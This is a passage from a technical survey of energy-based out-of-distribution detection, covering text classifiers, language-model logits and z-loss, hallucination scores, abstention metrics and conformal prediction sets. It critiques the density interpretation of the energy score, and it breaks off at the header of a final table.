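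The choice of benchmark also matters. *Spreading Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* criticises earlier benchmarks for choosing OOD nodes at random and proposes one in which OOD status spreads between neighbours like an infection. Averaging scores over neighbours should work well inside a large cluster of OOD nodes, where most neighbours share the same status, and worst at the start of the spread, when a single new OOD node has only in-distribution neighbours.

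### What the adaptations keep and add

The adaptations are more alike in their formula than in their theory. JointEnergy applies the log of a sum of exponentials to multi-label classification, where the free offset disappears, while GNNSafe and energy-aware NECO still have the same offset. DeGEM instead keeps the idea of an energy that defines a density, but doesn't use the classifier's logits.

| Method | Keeps from the original score | Adds | What sets the overall level |
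|---|---|---|---|
| JointEnergy | The formula, for each label | A sum over labels | The fixed logit of 0 for "absent" |
| PEBAL | The formula, for each pixel | An abstention class and outlier training | Two energy margins |
| DenseHybrid | The formula and the density reading | A discriminator and outlier training | A push downwards on outliers, with no margin |
| Energy-aware NECO | The unchanged score | A measure of feature direction | Ordinary training |
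| GNNSafe | The unchanged score, for each node | An average over neighbours | Ordinary training |
| NODESAFE | GNNSafe's averaged score | Penalties on uneven logits | A penalty on differences in the logit sum |
| DeGEM | The idea of an energy as a density | A new output and density training on features | The contrast between real and generated features |

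## Energy scores for text classifiers and language models

A network that sorts customer messages by topic outputs one logit per class, as an image classifier does, so the energy score applies to it unchanged. A language model also ends in a softmax, but its classes are the tokens (words or parts of words) that could come next, and it computes new logits for every token it generates. Researchers have used these logits for two different tasks, detecting prompts unlike the training data and detecting wrong answers.

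### Intent classifiers

Much of the research on text classifiers concerns intent detection, or working out what a user's message asks for. CLINC150, a standard dataset, covers 150 intents from many domains, and Banking77 covers 77 closely related banking requests. Researchers call a message "out-of-scope" if it fits none of the known intents.

*ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) applies the free-offset objection to systems that match a message to a list of options. Rejecting a message because its free energy is too high relies on an offset that the loss doesn't fix, so any success depends on "regularities that training happens to produce". The MSP has no such offset, but it has the same value when all the options are equally bad as when they are all equally good (0.25 with four options).

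Marín's solution is to add an "empty answer" whose energy is always zero. The network gives each option y a depth $a_y \ge 0$, which is minus its energy, and the probability of the option is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{a_y/T} - 1}{e^b + \sum_j \left(e^{a_j/T} - 1\right)}$$

T and b are learned constants, the same for every message, and $e^b$ is the weight of the empty answer. An option of depth zero gets no probability. Adding a constant to every energy would move the empty answer away from zero, so the energies have no free offset. JointEnergy similarly removes the offset by fixing the logit for "absent" at 0. The model abstains when no option is deeper than T log(1 + e^b), which is 1.17 in the released version.

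Most of the benefit came from the training data, because 30% of the training lists had no correct option. With the same encoder and data, the fixed zero was slightly better than a learned rejection class, and clearly better than a threshold on the softmax, at separating messages with an acceptable option from messages without one. On 450 test cases without a correct option, ZeroPoint wrongly chose one 31.8% of the time, compared with 39.3% for a larger model, Strands Decider 2B. But when a correct option existed, ZeroPoint ranked it first in only 43.8% of cases, compared with 58.4% for the larger model.

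Another approach uses distances between messages instead of logits. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, used a small pretrained encoder without further training. They divided each intent's training messages into two clusters, drew a boundary around each cluster, and rejected any message outside all the boundaries. On CLINC150, Banking77 and a set of programming questions, the method's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for out-of-scope messages was 0.85% to 17.12% higher than those of the other methods tested, which included the MSP but not energy.

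*Trust The Typical* (2026) tested energy on the harder task of flagging unsafe prompts as unfamiliar. Across twelve results, energy's AUROC ranged from 46% to 59%, close to chance, and its FPR95 was never below 92%. The Mahalanobis distance varied more, with AUROCs from 22% to 73%. Distances to the nearest training examples gave reasonable AUROCs on toxicity benchmarks, but their FPR95 was above 80%. The paper concludes that these methods are inherently limited for safety detection. The task may be part of the problem, since a harmful request can use ordinary words and a harmless one can be unusual.

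These comparisons from 2025 and 2026 don't show whether energy or the MSP is better for text, because none tests both on the same text classifier. A test on sound recordings gives a hint. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on recordings of seven types of machine and used eight other types as OOD inputs. They tested both scores, but described their own method as reducing FPR95 from the MSP's 36.43% to 22.35%, which suggests that energy did no better than the MSP.

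### Borrowed outliers for code and text

Soon after energy-margin fine-tuning was used on images, Bui and Yu (2021) applied it to program code in *Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code*. A classifier trained on POJ104, a collection of 52,000 programs in 104 classes, has to put every new program into one of those classes. To address this, they propose using code snippets from public repositories such as GitHub as auxiliary outliers, which are easy to collect because they need no class labels.

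Bui and Yu use the same loss as Liu and colleagues, with the same weight of 0.1. They describe it as an alternative to cross-entropy, although it includes cross-entropy. They also repeat the swapped margin values from Liu and colleagues' main text, −3 to −7 for familiar code and −15 to −27 for outliers.

Bui and Yu applied the method to five kinds of network on two tasks, classifying programs and predicting method names. They report that the energy score beats softmax confidence, the Mahalanobis score and ODIN by a large margin. This supports combining energy and outlier training more than using the score alone, because most of the gain in the image experiments came from training on outliers. Bui and Yu also tested the networks on programs rewritten without changing what they do, and found that energy training made the predictions more stable.

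For intent detection, a few hundred outliers can be enough to train a useful detector without energy scores. *DROID* (2025) used 100 messages from other domains and 100 synthetic ones with Banking77. The F1 score for unknown intents was about 94% when 25% of the intents were known, and between 86% and 88% when 75% were known, probably because more of the unknown requests then closely resembled a known one.

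### Routing between small and large models

An early use of energy scores with language models was to save computation. *E-LANG* (Akbari, Banitalebi-Dehkordi and Zhang, 2022) sent each input first to a small model, T5-large, and passed it to a large one, T5-11B, if the small model's energy score was below a threshold. T5-11B needs about 20 times as much computation per input as T5-large.

T5 produces text instead of class logits, so Akbari and colleagues trained an extra linear classifier on the small model's frozen encoder and computed the energy from its outputs. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the small model handled 49% of the inputs and the combined system matched the large model's accuracy of 91.7%. Computation fell by an average factor of 3.3 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI, and by 2.9 on the harder SuperGLUE. Running time fell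 by smaller average factors, 1.8 on GLUE and 2.0 on SuperGLUE. Accuracy usually stayed about the same, but on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, it dropped from 93% to 90%.

Akbari and colleagues justify the energy score by repeating the density argument, including the claim that the MSP is misaligned with the density. But the extra classifier has the same free offset as any other classifier. Routing also depends on whether the small model will answer correctly, which is different from whether the input is familiar. Good routing is therefore weak evidence that energy follows density.

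For translation, they computed a log-sum-exp over the whole vocabulary at each output position and averaged the results. On English-to-Romanian, the system matched the large model's quality but ran only 1.1 times as fast.

### Energy at each token

Write $x_{1:t}$ for the first t tokens of a text and $f_v(x_{1:t})$ for the logit that the model gives to token v as the next one. The vocabulary-level energy score is

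$$S(x_{1:t}) = \log \sum_{v} e^{f_v(x_{1:t})}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens. The model produces one such value for each position in the text.

Language models are trained with cross-entropy on the next token, so their logits also have a free offset. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of only three tokens continues "The capital of Italy is" with logits of 4 for Rome, 2 for Milan and 1 for Sydney. A second model gives them logits of 14, 12 and 11. Both models assign the same probabilities to all three tokens, including 0.844 to Rome, but the energy score is 4.17 for the first model and 14.17 for the second. The offset can also vary from one position to the next, so even within one model a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the text is more familiar.

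Language models also have less need for the density argument. An image classifier has no direct way to compute the probability of an image, but an ordinary language model can compute the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. For S to follow this probability exactly, it would have to satisfy

$$S(x_{1:t}) = S(x_{1:t-1}) + \log p(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})$$

at every step. The score would then fall with each token, and fall furthest after unlikely ones. Nothing in the training loss enforces this.

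### Z-loss

Some training recipes do constrain S, but in a way that makes it less informative. They add a penalty called z-loss to the cross-entropy:

$$-\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}) + \alpha\, S(x_{1:t})^2$$

*Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) describes the penalty as widely used and cites Mesh TensorFlow and Google's PaLM as early examples. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open language model, gives the usual weight, α = 0.0001. The classification loss in *The Z-loss* (2016) has the same name but is unrelated to this penalty.

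Z-loss is meant to keep training stable. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) reproduced a failure in which the logits drift to very negative values late in training. This happened at high learning rates in models of any size trained without weight decay. Z-loss fixed it, and weight decay also helped in the larger models. The drift is an example of the free offset, since adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the cross-entropy.

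Z-loss supplies this missing preference. Its gradient with respect to the logit of token v is 2αS times the probability of v, which sums to 2αS over the vocabulary, while the cross-entropy gradient sums to zero. For any set of next-token probabilities, exactly one offset makes S zero, and every logit then equals the log of its token's probability. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) points out that many sets of logits minimize z-loss, such as a logit of −log V for every token in a vocabulary of V tokens. These sets differ in their probabilities, which the cross-entropy determines.

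If z-loss worked perfectly, S would be zero after every text, familiar or not, and its AUROC would be exactly 50%. In practice the penalty is weak (a score of 5 adds only 0.0025 to the loss), so S can still vary between texts. Those differences might happen to be useful, but training with z-loss tends to reduce them.

The value also reflects details of the training run. During the development of OLMo 2, two implementations of z-loss gave the same loss but different gradients. This affected neither the cross-entropy nor performance on later tasks in the developers' experiments, but they still retrained from the point where the implementations diverged. *PLaMo-100B* (2024), on a Japanese language model, reports that z-loss often changed more than other measures when something went wrong in training, such as a bug. Z-loss is therefore useful for monitoring training, but a threshold on S from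 one model may not suit another.

### Unfamiliar prompts

Hofmann and colleagues distinguish unfamiliar prompts from wrong answers, and study how to detect unfamiliar prompts. For a model trained to summarise news, a cooking recipe is an unfamiliar prompt even if the model summarises it well. A model that misstates the capital of Italy has given a wrong answer to a familiar question.

They tested a summariser trained on BBC articles, using other news sources, Reddit posts and casual dialogues as OOD inputs. They also trained an English-to-French translator and tested it on texts from other domains, including law, medicine and film subtitles. Each cell gives the mean AUROC, then FPR95, in %.

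| Score | Summarisation | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the output | 63.75 / 63.21 | 72.25 / 77.08 |
| Entropy of the output | 79.30 / 56.30 | 69.05 / 77.90 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the input | 88.44 / 39.69 | 70.96 / 80.49 |
| AP-OOD on the input | 98.91 / 4.67 | 74.81 / 75.25 |

Perplexity measures how improbable generated text is under the model that wrote it. It works poorly for summaries. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail its AUROC was 41.65%, so the model tended to assign higher probability to its summaries of these unfamiliar articles than to its summaries of BBC articles. This may be partly because such summarisers are known to output the sentence "All images are copyrighted" often when given CNN articles, and a model can assign that sentence a high probability.

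Distances between features worked much better for summarisation, but not clearly better for translation. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because an article has many valid summaries, which makes the output probabilities uncertain even for familiar inputs, whereas a sentence has fewer valid translations.

Hofmann and colleagues left energy and the MSP out of these tests because, they write, the two scores don't apply to the tokens of such models. Energy can in fact be computed there, as E-LANG had shown for translation, but averaging it over tokens could hide information. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token sequences. Familiar sequences have features near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and unfamiliar ones have features near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). All the averages are close to (0, 0), so the difference disappears. Their method learns which tokens to emphasise instead of averaging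 them equally.

It is hard to tell which prompts are unfamiliar to a general-purpose language model, because its training data are vast and often secret, and it is trained in several phases on different data. This may be one reason recent work on logit energies has focused on wrong answers.

### Semantic Energy

One way to detect invented answers, or hallucinations, is to ask the model the same question several times. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how evenly their probability is spread over the groups. If every answer means the same thing, the semantic entropy is zero and the answer counts as reliable. But a model can repeat the same mistake every time, and *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of such unanimous answers are wrong in some datasets.

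Their method also samples several answers and groups them by meaning, but it scores each group using logits. For a group C out of n sampled answers, where answer i has $T_i$ tokens, the uncertainty is

$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in C} \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} f_{x_t}$$

where $f_{x_t}$ is the logit of the token that the model actually wrote. Lower values mean a more reliable answer. Despite its name, this isn't the log-sum-exp but an average of single logits.

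Ma and colleagues tested two models on factual questions in Chinese (CSQA) and English (TriviaQA). The table gives AUROCs in % for separating right answers from wrong ones, first for all questions and then only for those where every sampled answer had the same meaning.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, all | Semantic Energy, all | Semantic entropy, unanimous | Semantic Energy, unanimous |
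|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 71.6 | 76.1 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 69.6 | 74.8 | 50.0 | 62.1 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 77.4 | 80.2 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 75.1 | 81.0 | 50.0 | 65.8 |

Semantic Energy beats semantic entropy in every comparison, by 3 to 6 points on the full set of questions. On the unanimous questions, semantic entropy gets exactly 50% because it gives them all the same score, so almost any measure of confidence would do better. Average token probability could also break these ties, but semantic entropy was the only baseline, so the experiment doesn't show that raw logits are better than probabilities.

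A token's logit is the log of its probability plus S, so the free offset affects Semantic Energy directly. Even an offset that is the same for every text can change the ranking. Suppose the average logit is 20. A group containing all five sampled answers has an uncertainty of −20 and a group of two of them has −8, so the larger group looks more reliable. Subtracting 30 from every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged. But the uncertainties become 10 and 4, so the smaller group looks more reliable.

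Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits are not strictly energies, and say that they behave like energies only because of how networks are initialised and regularised. They attribute the problem to cross-entropy ignoring the scale of the logits, but it actually ignores a constant added to all of them.

*HalluField* (2025) uses related measures, the changes in energy and entropy at several temperatures. For three small language models tested on the question sets TriviaQA and SQuAD, these measures were higher on average for invented answers. How well they separated right answers from wrong ones varied with the temperature, so the method combines results from several temperatures.

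### Spilled energy

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, need only one answer. They compare two numbers from consecutive steps, the logit of the token that the model has just written and the log-sum-exp at the next position. Their spilled energy is the difference:

$$\Delta_t = S(x_{1:t}) - f_{x_t}(x_{1:t-1})$$

The paper's definition also includes an expression with the opposite sign. The version here fits its statement that wrong answers have higher values.

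Minut and colleagues argue that the two numbers should be equal because both represent the energy of the same text, $x_{1:t}$. They would be equal if S followed the probability of the text exactly, but a model can give correct next-token probabilities without the two being equal. Starting from the first token, one can add the same number to every logit at each position so that their log-sum-exp equals the logit of the token just written. The model's probabilities stay the same, and the spilled energy becomes zero everywhere, for both right and wrong answers.

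Replacing the logit with S plus the log-probability shows what the score measures:

$$\Delta_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}) + S(x_{1:t}) - S(x_{1:t-1})$$

The first term is how surprising the token was, and the rest is the change in the energy score from one position to the next. In the earlier example, Rome has a logit of 4 and a surprise of 0.17. If S rises from 4.17 to 6, the spilled energy is 2, of which 1.83 comes from the change in S. If z-loss held S at zero, spilled energy would equal the surprise, which depends only on the token's probability.

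The main experiments covered nine datasets, including factual questions, mathematics and film reviews. The baselines were the raw logit, small classifiers trained on the model's internal features (probes), and p(true), the probability the model assigns to its answer being correct. The baselines didn't include semantic entropy or the normalised token probability. The table gives average AUROCs in %, using the better of two versions of the log-sum-exp.

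| Model | p(true) | Probes | Raw logit | Log-sum-exp | Spilled energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 54.90 | 62.84 | 56.89 | 59.36 | 68.69 |
| LLaMA-3, instruction-tuned | 51.29 | 64.16 | 54.62 | 65.72 | 73.16 |
| Mistral | 51.36 | 62.11 | 49.51 | 77.19 | 73.94 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 55.88 | 65.56 | 63.44 | 71.12 | 77.49 |

Spilled energy has the highest average on three of the four models. But the probe results are averages over probes trained on each of the nine datasets, so most of these probes were tested on a dataset they weren't trained on. When training and test data came from the same dataset, the probes averaged 86% on the instruction-tuned LLaMA, well above spilled energy. Spilled energy needs no training and works on some tasks that a probe hasn't seen, but with the same model it was close to chance on others, such as film reviews (47.66%) and Winogrande's pronoun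 puzzles (55.11%).

The comparison with raw logits depends on how the scores are combined when an answer has several tokens. The table uses the maximum for the logit and the minimum for spilled energy. Using the minimum for the logit as well raises its average on the base LLaMA from 56.89% to 72.57%, above spilled energy's 68.69%.

Choosing the minimum or maximum log-sum-exp also seems to determine whether high or low values count as signs of an error. On the film reviews, the AUROCs for the two versions add up to exactly 100% for every model, as they would if each answer had one token and the two versions ranked answers by the same number in opposite orders.

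Used alone, a high log-sum-exp can indicate a correct answer with one model and a wrong answer with another. Minut and colleagues say in their slides that a low marginal energy, meaning a high log-sum-exp, suggests a correct answer. But on MNLI, the maximum version had an AUROC of 89.90% with the instruction-tuned LLaMA and 10.93% with the base model, so further training reversed the ranking. We would expect this instability because the loss doesn't constrain the level of the log-sum-exp, although the experiments don't isolate this as the cause.

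Spilled energy also works best when the detector uses only the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Rome" in a longer sentence. This restriction raised the average AUROC by 24 points. On other tokens, the detector gives false alarms, especially on punctuation and the first words of sentences, where many continuations are plausible. For open-ended questions, a second language model has to find the answer tokens. It found them for 87% to 94% of the answers, and Minut and colleagues excluded the rest from the evaluation.

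## Energy as a signal for when to abstain

Many systems that use a classifier can abstain, for example by passing an image to a person. They should abstain on unfamiliar inputs, for which every available answer is wrong, and on familiar inputs that the classifier would get wrong. OOD tests measure only how well a score separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, so rejecting a familiar image counts as a mistake even if the classifier would have mislabelled it. A score can therefore do well in these tests and still be a poor guide to when to abstain.

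Suppose a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks receives an X-ray and two photographs similar to its training images. One photograph shows a dog that looks much like a cat, and the other clearly shows a truck.

| Input | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | MSP | Energy score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8, 7.9, 0 | 0.52 | 8.64 | Cat (wrong) |
| Truck | 0, 0, 5 | 0.99 | 5.01 | Truck (right) |
| X-ray | 3, 1, 1 | 0.79 | 3.24 | Cat (wrong) |

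Energy ranks both photographs above the X-ray, so its AUROC for OOD detection is 100%. The MSP ranks the dog below the X-ray, so its AUROC is only 50%. But if the system classifies only one of the three images, it should choose the truck. The MSP selects the truck, while energy selects the misclassified dog. Energy doesn't penalise the tie between cat and dog, which helps identify the dog as in-distribution, but means the score doesn't reflect the likely misclassification.

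### Risk and coverage

An abstaining system's coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, and plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average risk over all thresholds, so lower is better.

In the example, a system using the MSP answers the truck first, then the X-ray and then the dog. Its risk at the three levels of coverage is 0%, 50% and 67%, which averages 39%. A system using energy answers the dog first, then the truck and then the X-ray, so its risk is 100%, 50% and 67%, which averages 72%. In this example, energy is a worse signal than the MSP for when to abstain, even though it detects OOD inputs better.

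A newer variant, the AUGRC, divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of inputs instead of the number answered. This gives less weight to mistakes at low coverage, where a single wrong answer can make the risk 100%. The AUGRC is 33% for the MSP and 44% for energy.

The best possible ranking of inputs for abstention combines q, the probability that an input is familiar, and m, the true probability of its most likely class if it is. The classifier's best answer is right with probability q × m, so the system should abstain where this product is lowest. If every input is familiar, q is 1 and only m matters. The MSP estimates m, so if the class probabilities are accurate, energy can't beat it at finding errors on familiar data and can help only as a signal of q.

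### FD-Shifts

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that most OOD research on classifiers aims to catch wrong predictions but measures something else. In their benchmark, FD-Shifts, they use the AURC to compare scores on familiar images, altered images of known classes, and images of new classes. When testing on new classes, they leave out familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, so that rejecting those images doesn't affect a score's AURC.

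They tested the maximum logit but not energy. The table gives the AURC multiplied by 1,000, so 70.2 means an average risk of 7.02%. Values for new classes are high because every image from a new class counts as an error. Only comparisons within the same row and network are informative.

| Test images | CNN, MSP | CNN, maximum logit | ViT, MSP | ViT, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 70.2 | 87.6 | 14.2 | 23.5 |
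| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 312 | 69.0 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 312 | 318 | 238 | 226 |
| CIFAR-10, with house numbers as new classes | 429 | 421 | 404 | 401 |
| Wildlife cameras, familiar | 62.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 | 111 |
| Tissue slides, familiar | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is clearly better than the maximum logit on familiar and corrupted images. The maximum logit is better only on new classes, and by smaller margins. Across the whole benchmark, no published method consistently beat softmax confidence, and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores outperformed it mainly on new classes far from the training data.

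Energy would probably do somewhat worse than the maximum logit at finding errors, because it adds the most to the scores of the least confident predictions.

The tissue slides have only two classes, tumour and normal. If the mean of the two logits is the same for every image, the MSP and the maximum logit rank images identically, which would explain the equal results on the CNN. The results differ on the ViT, so its mean logit must vary between images.

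Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make the MSP look worse than it is. In 32-bit arithmetic, many large probabilities round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. On familiar photographs from BREEDS, a dataset based on ImageNet, the ViT's AURC (again multiplied by 1,000) for the MSP was 4.56 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1.89 in 64-bit. The maximum logit scored 3.49, so it appears better than the MSP in 32-bit arithmetic but worse in 64-bit. Energy doesn't saturate in this way, so 32-bit comparisons can unfairly favour it.

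### A comparison that includes energy

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) extended this approach to about 20 scores, including energy. They trained a 13-layer convolutional network (VGG-13) from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained ViT on CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100, and Tiny ImageNet. They sorted the out-of-distribution datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training images in CLIP's feature space.

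Because AURC and AUGRC values vary so much between datasets, the paper compares ranks and tests whether the differences could be due to chance. It illustrates the procedure with six scores for finding errors on familiar CIFAR-10 images. The ranks are averages over 15 runs, five for each of three training methods, and the AUGRCs come from one of those runs.

| Score | AUGRC, one run | Average rank of 6 | Not clearly different from |
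|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 4.619 | 1.67 | Learned confidence |
| Learned confidence | 4.453 | 2.20 | GEN, MSP |
| MSP | 4.737 | 3.07 | Learned confidence, CTM |
| CTM | 5.479 | 3.94 | MSP, fDBD |
| fDBD | 5.677 | 4.60 | CTM |
| Energy | 5.811 | 5.53 | None |

GEN is a form of entropy computed from the softmax probabilities. CTM measures how closely the direction of an image's features matches that of a class vector, and fDBD measures the distance from the features to the boundaries between classes. Energy was significantly worse than all five other scores. In the run shown, its AUGRC was 23% higher than the MSP's. This example covers only one dataset, but scores based on class probabilities were also best at finding errors in the full comparison, on both kinds of network.

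Different scores did best when the task was to reject OOD images. On the convolutional network, energy, the maximum logit and NNGuide, which multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to nearby training images, were consistently in the top group for near-OOD images. As the shift grew, geometric scores such as CTM and fDBD did best, especially with more classes. On the ViT, the most consistent methods were GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient, and a method that measures how well the main patterns in the training features can reconstruct an image's features.

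Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that energy fails on far-OOD images because some of them have unusually long feature vectors. CTM doesn't use this length, and fDBD divides by the distance from the average training feature. Their explanation fits energy's known dependence on feature length, but the experiments don't isolate length as the cause.

### Joining softmax confidence with another score

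Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured the two aims separately. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and used nine OOD collections. In this table, a detector should accept only familiar images that the classifier labels correctly. FPR95 is the share of errors or OOD images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of those correct predictions. All values are percentages.

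| Score | Errors, AUROC | Errors, FPR95 | OOD, AUROC | OOD, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.41 | 52.13 | 91.00 | 43.25 |
| Entropy | 90.07 | 54.05 | 91.81 | 38.24 |
| Energy | 82.05 | 69.79 | 92.06 | 35.32 |

Switching from the MSP to energy raises the OOD AUROC by 1.1 points but lowers the error AUROC by 8.4. Switching to entropy gives about three quarters of that OOD gain and lowers the error AUROC by only 0.3 points. On a DenseNet-121, energy's error AUROC was also about 8 points below the MSP's (82.12% against 90.30%).

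These results also suggest that ordinary OOD tests overstate energy's value. Xia and Bouganis show that energy beats the MSP on iNaturalist's plant photographs when the goal is to accept all familiar images. When the goal is to accept only those the classifier gets right, the AUROCs are almost equal, at 94.13% for energy and 94.23% for the MSP. Energy's advantage here comes mainly from giving higher scores to familiar images that the classifier gets wrong.

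Their method, SIRC (softmax information retaining combination), keeps the MSP's ability to find errors and adds a second score, $S_2$, that is lower for OOD inputs:

$$C(x) = -\left(1 - \mathrm{MSP}(x)\right)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2(x) - a)}\right)$$

The constants a = μ − 3σ and b = 1/σ use the mean μ and standard deviation σ of $S_2$ on familiar data. For an input with an average $S_2$, the last factor is 1.05, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the MSP. At six standard deviations below the mean, the factor is 21.1, so an input with an MSP of 0.95 gets a combined score of −1.05, lower than that of any input with an average $S_2$.

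For the second score, Xia and Bouganis tried the length of the feature vector and Residual, which is based on the part of the vector outside the main directions of the training features. They didn't use energy. SIRC with the MSP and Residual accepted 52.10% of errors and 34.98% of OOD images, so it kept the MSP's performance on errors and slightly improved on energy's average FPR95 for OOD images.

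The formula also limits the damage from a poor second score. On frames from colonoscopy videos, Residual alone had an AUROC of 38.09%, worse than chance, but SIRC scored 95.52%, close to the MSP's 95.75%. ViM, a detector that adds Residual to energy, was less robust and accepted 44.55% of these frames, compared with 14.19% for energy alone.

### Reweighting prediction sets

A classifier can give a set of possible labels instead of either giving one label or abstaining, and a large set indicates that the classifier is unsure. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It gives every label a score a(x, y) that is higher for less plausible labels. It then sets a threshold so that 95% of the correct labels in held-out data score at or below it. For a new input, the set includes every label that scores at or below this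 threshold.

Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, multiply each label's score by a function of the energy score:

$$a_E(x, y) = a(x, y) \cdot \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta S(x)}\right)$$

With β = 1 and an energy score of several units, the factor is almost exactly S(x). If the threshold for the new scores is 9, the set for an input with an energy score of 18 contains the labels whose original score is at most 0.5, and the set for an input with an energy score of 10 contains those with original scores up to 0.9. Inputs with low energy scores therefore get larger sets.

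Any fixed positive factor would preserve the coverage guarantee, so the guarantee holds even if energy doesn't follow the density. The sizes of the sets, however, depend on the free offset. Adding 100 to every logit would change the two factors from 18 and 10 to 118 and 110, so the two inputs would have nearly the same limit and the method would lose most of its effect.

The table gives the average number of labels per set at 95% coverage using APS, a standard method that scores each label by adding up the probabilities of the labels ranked at or above it.

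| Data | APS | APS with energy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 6.91 | 6.49 |
| ImageNet | 3.99 | 3.84 |
| Places365 | 14.28 | 12.98 |
| CIFAR-100, unequal classes | 17.22 | 13.30 |

The gain is modest on balanced data and larger when some classes have fewer training images. Akhavan Attar and colleagues expect energy to help rare classes because a network trained on few examples of a class tends to give images of that class lower energy scores, and therefore larger prediction sets. They state this as a theorem, but it can't follow from a low classification loss alone, because adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes its energy score without changing the loss. Their measurements on CIFAR-100 do show the expected pattern.

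The result in the table doesn't establish a benefit for rare classes. Both methods cover 95% of all test images, but that average could hide poor coverage of the rare classes. The imbalance was also mild, since the formula used to create it gives the rarest class about 61% as many training images as the most common one.

The same researchers gave a CIFAR-100 network photographs of scenes, for which large sets are desirable. At 90% coverage on familiar data, using energy raised the average size of APS sets for scenes from 6.18 to 86.76 labels out of 100, while sets for familiar images averaged 3.16. With RAPS, a variant that penalises low-ranked labels, the average for scenes rose only from 3.70 to 5.53. The difference is probably because APS label scores can't exceed 1, so an input's set contains every label once its limit passes 1.

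The APS figures imply surprisingly good detection. Rejecting every image with more than 50 labels would keep at least 93% of familiar images and at most 27% of the scenes. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, an energy detector that kept 95% of CIFAR-100 images also kept 81% of scenes. The two experiments used different networks, and differences in image preparation could also matter, so the APS result needs replication.

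### Whether logits answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues against using logits for OOD detection at all. Logits show which known label fits best and how clearly, but an OOD detector has to determine whether the input came from another distribution. For example, a familiar image can fit two labels equally well, while an unfamiliar one can strongly resemble a single class.

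To test ambiguous images of familiar classes, the researchers selected ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given several valid labels. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. To test confident mistakes, they used striped patterns from the Textures collection. The MSP, maximum logit, entropy and energy all performed close to chance on these images.

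They also tested 14 ImageNet models on three OOD collections. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, each of the four logit-based scores accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average. Larger models trained on more data accepted fewer. For images of new classes from the wider ImageNet collection, the maximum logit accepted 80.4% with a ResNet-50 and 44.8% with ViT-G/14, a much larger model pretrained on images from the internet.

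Some of the information missing from the logits is also missing from the network's features. A network trained to separate airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%. Because the logits are computed from the features, no function of the logits can recover a difference that the features have lost.

The objection also applies to scores that follow the input density exactly. In one of the paper's examples, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. Ranking inputs by the exact familiar density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking them by value, with the lowest as the most familiar, gives 92.1%, the best possible result, but choosing that ranking requires knowing where the OOD inputs lie.

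For abstention, the objection is strongest for confident mistakes such as those on the striped patterns. Low confidence on an ambiguous familiar image is often useful, because the answer may well be wrong. In one of the paper's language tests, a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag about 95% of examples from SNLI, which contains sentences based on image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the model's training data, so the model may answer many of these examples correctly, and a system should then accept them.

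A practical reply is that a detector can be useful even if it doesn't measure the right quantity, as long as it prevents enough mistakes. We can check this for energy using Xia and Bouganis' results. Their ResNet-50 networks misclassified 19.01% of familiar images. The table gives the expected number of wrong answers per 1,000 inputs when each detector accepts 95% of correct predictions, so the number of right answers is the same for every detector.

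| Share of OOD inputs | MSP | Entropy | Energy | SIRC (MSP and Residual) |
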